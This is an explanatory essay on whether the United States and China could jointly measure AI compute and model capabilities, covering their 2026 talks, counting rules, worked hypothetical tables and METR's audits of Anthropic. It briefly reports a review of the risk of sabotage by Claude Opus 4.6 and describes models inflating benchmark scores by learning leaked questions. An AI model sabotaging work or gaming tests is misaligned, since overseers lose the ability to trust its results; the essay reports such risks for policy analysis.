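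Individual researchers have gone further than their governments. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, had contributors from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and American universities and companies. They argued that competitors can share some safety research without giving much away, as rival aircraft makers share information about accidents, and they listed methods of assessing risk among their research priorities. Nobody who signed it promised to share a test or open a laboratory, so it is better evidence that scientists agree on what to study than that their governments would let them study it together.

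### What Washington and Beijing agreed

On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Treasury Secretary Bessent had proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. On the day of the announcement, President Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is."

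The summit in Washington ended the next day without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). But the White House and China's State Council then issued nearly identical statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promising a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. The passages on AI did not mention testing models or counting compute.

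In a November speech before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A summary printed with The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) presented this expectation as a plan, stating that the dialogue "will share testing methods". Even sharing methods would fall well short of a joint test, because the two governments could do it without seeing each other's results.

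Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that one guardrail requires humans to take part in any major military decision that uses AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. There is no sign that the leaders agreed to test models together or to compare compute totals.

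The incident channel may nevertheless create a need for shared measurement. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. They will also have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. If the threshold depends on what a model can do, such as breaking into a power company's network without help, the two sides will need a test they both trust.

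### A Chinese-led organisation

In July 2026, China also launched its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes it as an offer to developing countries to share AI, so that a few American companies do not dominate the technology.

A month later, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI listed the organisation among China's contributions to the world in *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (Sun, 2026). Sun called for equal participation and a stronger voice for developing countries, and said China supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI. The speech did not mention shared data or joint tests. If the organisation started collecting data, it could fill some of the gaps that leave many countries out of Stanford's and Fudan's indexes.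 It could not settle the American total, because the United States, which has most of the world's compute, is not a member.

### Is measurement a good place to start?

Scholars at Fudan University think rivals could measure AI together. They point out that the EU's AI Act, the US government's voluntary risk framework and the main international standard all assume that someone can measure what a model does and compare it with others. That assumption is becoming less safe. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and the average score on an index of developers' openness fell from 58 to 40 in a year. The scholars expect more from joint work on measurement than from long debates over "grand concepts".

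A test of frontier models reveals who is winning the technological competition, which weakens the scholars' argument that tests are less sensitive than that competition. The test can also help the loser catch up, because a detailed account of a model's failures shows its developer what to fix.

American officials treat AI testing and technical leadership as parts of the same contest. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that American laboratories must stay ahead because this is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Developing countries have a related worry. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A government has good reason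 to avoid a test if it expects to lose chips or customers over a bad score.

The two views fit different kinds of measurement. A method for checking whether two laboratories score the same answer the same way offers neither country much of an advantage, but a ranking of hacking ability might help one of them. Counting chips falls between these, because the method is harmless but the result may lead to sanctions.

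### What a joint count of compute would need

The count would need a single unit. H100-equivalents are familiar, but Chinese delegates might object to a unit based on an American product. Petaflops in dense 16-bit arithmetic would measure the same thing, and Chinese agencies already publish their totals in 16-bit petaflops. The United States would give up very little by accepting that unit.

Counting rules would then have to settle what belongs in the total: whether chips count for the country where they stand or the country whose companies use them, whether they count when sold or when switched on, and how small a site may be before it drops out. The date matters more than it would for tanks. China's industry ministry reported growth of 177% in the year to June 2026, which works out at

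2.77^(1/12) ≈ 1.09,

or about 9% a month. Two perfect counts taken a month apart would differ by that much.

Each government would submit its own total under these rules, as European governments supplied energy projections for the RAINS model. It could also submit an estimate for a rival. Staff from several countries would compare the submissions with chipmakers' sales and the customs records of exporting and transit countries. Nvidia reports its sales to shareholders, but outsiders know much less about Huawei's output, and customs categories often mix AI chips with other equipment.

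A public log would record every revision, with the old figure, the new one and the reason. Such a log might have shown how much of the late-2025 jump in China's official total came from wider reporting. Where two governments still disagreed, the dataset would include both figures with each side's explanation. The UN Panel's report did not do this for its compute shares.

#### An invented disagreement

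Suppose that country A declares 1.2 million H100-equivalents and country B puts A's total at 1.8 million. They apply the rules one at a time, with these results in thousands:

| Rule | A's own total | B's estimate for A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1,200 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Count only chips on A's territory | 1,200 | 1,450 | 250 |
| Count only chips that are installed | 1,200 | 1,330 | 130 |
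| Rate every chip in 16-bit arithmetic | 1,200 | 1,430 | 230 |
| Include small sites | 1,280 | 1,430 | 150 |

B had included 350,000 H100-equivalents that A's companies rent abroad and 120,000 that were still in warehouses. It had also rated chips by their 8-bit speed, which halved the value of older chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic. Correcting the rating adds 100,000 to B's estimate and widens the gap. A's officials had left out small sites that held 80,000.

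The rules remove 450,000 of the original 600,000-chip gap, or three quarters. The remaining 150,000 are chips that B says smugglers brought in and A says do not exist. No definition can settle that disagreement, but customs records might settle part of it. If they showed that 60,000 of the disputed chips had stopped in a third country, B would lower its estimate to 1.37 million, and the dataset would list that figure beside A's 1.28 million.

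The last 90,000 could still matter under a cap. A would comply with a cap of 2 million by either count, but with a cap of 1.3 million it would comply by its own count and not by B's. Delegates could test possible caps this way before agreeing on one, much as delegates at the Law of the Sea conference tried out fees on the MIT model.

### Why capability tests are harder to share

Counting a chip does not change it, but a model can learn a test that its developer has seen. Suppose a model can solve half the tasks in a benchmark, but 30% of the questions have leaked and it has learned the answers to all of them. Its score rises to

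0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Rivals could each write half the questions and keep them secret until test day. Each would then know that its opponent had not seen its own half. The results might look like this:

| | A's questions | B's questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| B's model | 52% | 62% | 57% |

Each model does better on the questions from its own country. A's model scores 20 points higher on A's questions than on B's, while B's model scores 10 points lower, so the two home advantages add up to 30 points. If each model has a 15-point advantage, A's model is 3 points better. If only A's model had an advantage, because its developers saw A's questions in advance, B's model is 12 points better. If only B's model had an advantage, because its developers saw B's questions in advance, A's model is 18 points better.

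The table therefore shows that something is wrong, but not who caused it. The cause could also be innocent, because question writers in each country may choose subjects or phrasing that their own models handle well. The two sides could use each set of questions only once and then publish it, so that critics could look for such causes. But writing new questions costs money, and scores would be hard to compare from year to year.

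Some test questions would be too dangerous to exchange. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen needs correct answers, and neither government wants to give those to the other. For such subjects, the two governments might agree on a procedure and a scoring method, and each write its own questions.

### Secrecy, sanctions and money

Chinese operators hide their machines partly because publicity has led to sanctions, and both militaries have sites they will not discuss. Cryptography offers a partial remedy. A government would list its data centres and publish a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that reveals nothing about the entries but would change if anyone altered one. Inspectors would then choose a few entries at random and check only those. If 10 of 100 entries were false, inspectors who checked 10 would have about a two-in-three chance of finding a false one. But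 these checks would not reveal a data centre that the government had left off the list. To find it, inspectors would need satellite images, power records or intelligence, and the government would accuse them of spying.

American export rules are another obstacle, because some possible Chinese partners, including national supercomputing centres, are on the Entity List. These rules largely exempt published information, so the two sides could publish their counting rules and test software online. They could not do the same with secret test questions or access to unreleased models, which are the parts of a joint test that most need protection. Governments could grant licences for those, but could withdraw them in the next dispute.

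Governments might also use the submitted data as evidence for new sanctions. Participants could promise not to, but officials who had seen where a rival's chips were would struggle to ignore that information when they next revised the export rules.

Washington could instead offer something in return, such as looser chip controls. Xi wanted that in September, according to Roytburg. But the United States tightened its limits just before the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said afterwards that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips that American licences allow. He said this was because China is trying to build its own supply, Reuters reports. If that is right, permission to buy the H200 would be a weak incentive for disclosure, and Washington is unwilling to offer anything better.

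The amount of money needed is a smaller problem than how the funding would look. If Washington and Beijing paid equal shares, it would be hard to say that either had bought the result, and smaller payments from other countries could keep the staff from depending on the two rivals alone. Either large funder could still stop the work by leaving. When the US government stopped supporting IIASA, an American academy took over and the institute survived, but a Chinese academy would find it much harder to replace its government's support after a political quarrel.

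### Evidence inside companies

The best evidence about a model is often on its developer's own computers. In late 2026 METR, the Californian evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

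METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Readers cannot narrow that range, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

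Under the terms, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure which was right. A foreign analyst therefore cannot check METR's arithmetic or reach a different interpretation of the hidden evidence.

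The current remedy is for an outsider to read the full version and report on it. METR (2026) did this in March with an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In November it read a private version of a later risk report and publicly disagreed with part of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By contradicting the company that gave it access, METR showed some independence from Anthropic, but not from the United States. A Chinese ministry would have to take METR's word for everything that Anthropic removed.

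Adding a Chinese reviewer would answer that objection, but Anthropic would almost certainly refuse. It removed the evidence to avoid helping competitors, which include the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Scholars at Fudan University propose that regulators stop relying on companies' documents and obtain continuing rights of access, with joint audits by several agencies. This could work well within one country, but American and Chinese agencies have no power to enter the offices of companies in the other country, such as Moonshot in China or Anthropic in the United States.

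Each country could instead audit its own companies with the same checklist and publish the same kind of table, listing what the auditors saw and what they had to leave out. But a government could tell its auditors what to find. Before reporting on secret models, both countries' auditors could audit the same open-weight model and publish their results on the same day. Agreement would show that their methods match, though it would not prove that either team would be equally honest about a model that only its own side could see.
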